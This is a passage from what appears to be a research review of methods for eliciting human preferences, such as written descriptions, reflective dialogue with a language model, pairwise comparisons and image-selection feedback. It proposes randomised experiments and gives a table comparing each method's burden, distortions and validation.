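| Creates a lasting new preference | Less accurate | More accurate | More accurate |
| Shifts the preference temporarily | Less accurate | More accurate | Less accurate |

A lasting change isn't necessarily an improvement, so people would also need to try the results. For example, they could use a feed based on their earlier choices and one based on the dialogue for a week each, without knowing which was which. If they were happier with the dialogue-based feed, reflection would have helped in a way that matters to them.

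Researchers could also randomise the suggestions, so that half of the people hear that respect might involve clearing up rubbish and the other half hear that it might involve waiting for others. If the dialogue only reveals what people already think, the two groups' definitions shouldn't differ much. If each group mostly adopts the idea it heard, the system is supplying the preference.

None of these studies randomly assigned people to give feedback either in words or by choosing among options, over several rounds, when the researchers knew the target and the participants had to work from memory. The image-generation experiment in which people either rewrote prompts or picked variations came close, but its participants were copying a picture they had been given.

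The mushroom experiment on verbal overshadowing suggests how to build a suitable target. Researchers could train people to recognise a type of mushroom by eye, without giving them words for it. Some participants would then try to get an image generator to produce that type by describing corrections, and others by picking images. Because the researchers would know which mushrooms belong to the type, they could measure drift after every round. A final recognition test would show whether either method had changed what people remembered.

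In the table below, a known target is one that researchers fixed independently of the person's answers.

| Method | What it can convey | Burden | Known distortions | Checked against a known target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | What the person thinks to mention | Low to moderate | Omits exceptions and the tacit part | Yes, by having people copy pictures |
| Questions from a language model | Articulable details the person forgot | About five minutes in Li and colleagues' study | Suggestions may become answers, and requests can become too narrow | No, only against people's own judgments |
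| Reflective dialogue | Reasons, exceptions and conditional rules | 16 to 18 minutes | May change the preference it measures | No, only against labels given afterwards |
| Free comments on a demonstration | Reactions the person can put into words | About six minutes | Misses whatever goes unsaid | No, only against people's approval and their own words |
| Pairwise comparison | Articulable and tacit preferences, if the options differ in the right ways | Low per choice, high in total | Doesn't reveal the reason, and depends on how the algorithm interprets choices | Yes, with known rewards |
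| Group comparison | The same, for items people can take in at a glance | More demanding, but more data per minute | One careless judgment produces several wrong pairs | Yes, with a goal stated in advance |
| Choosing whole faces | Tacit parts of a remembered face | About an hour | Limited by the faces the software can make | Yes, by whether others can name the face |
| Choices with named features | Preferences and some of the reasons for them | Little more than choices alone | Treats unmentioned features as irrelevant | Yes, in simulations |
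| Training raters or changing the question | Answers that the algorithm can interpret correctly | Low for a new question, high for training | May exclude things the person cares about | Yes, with point values taught in advance |
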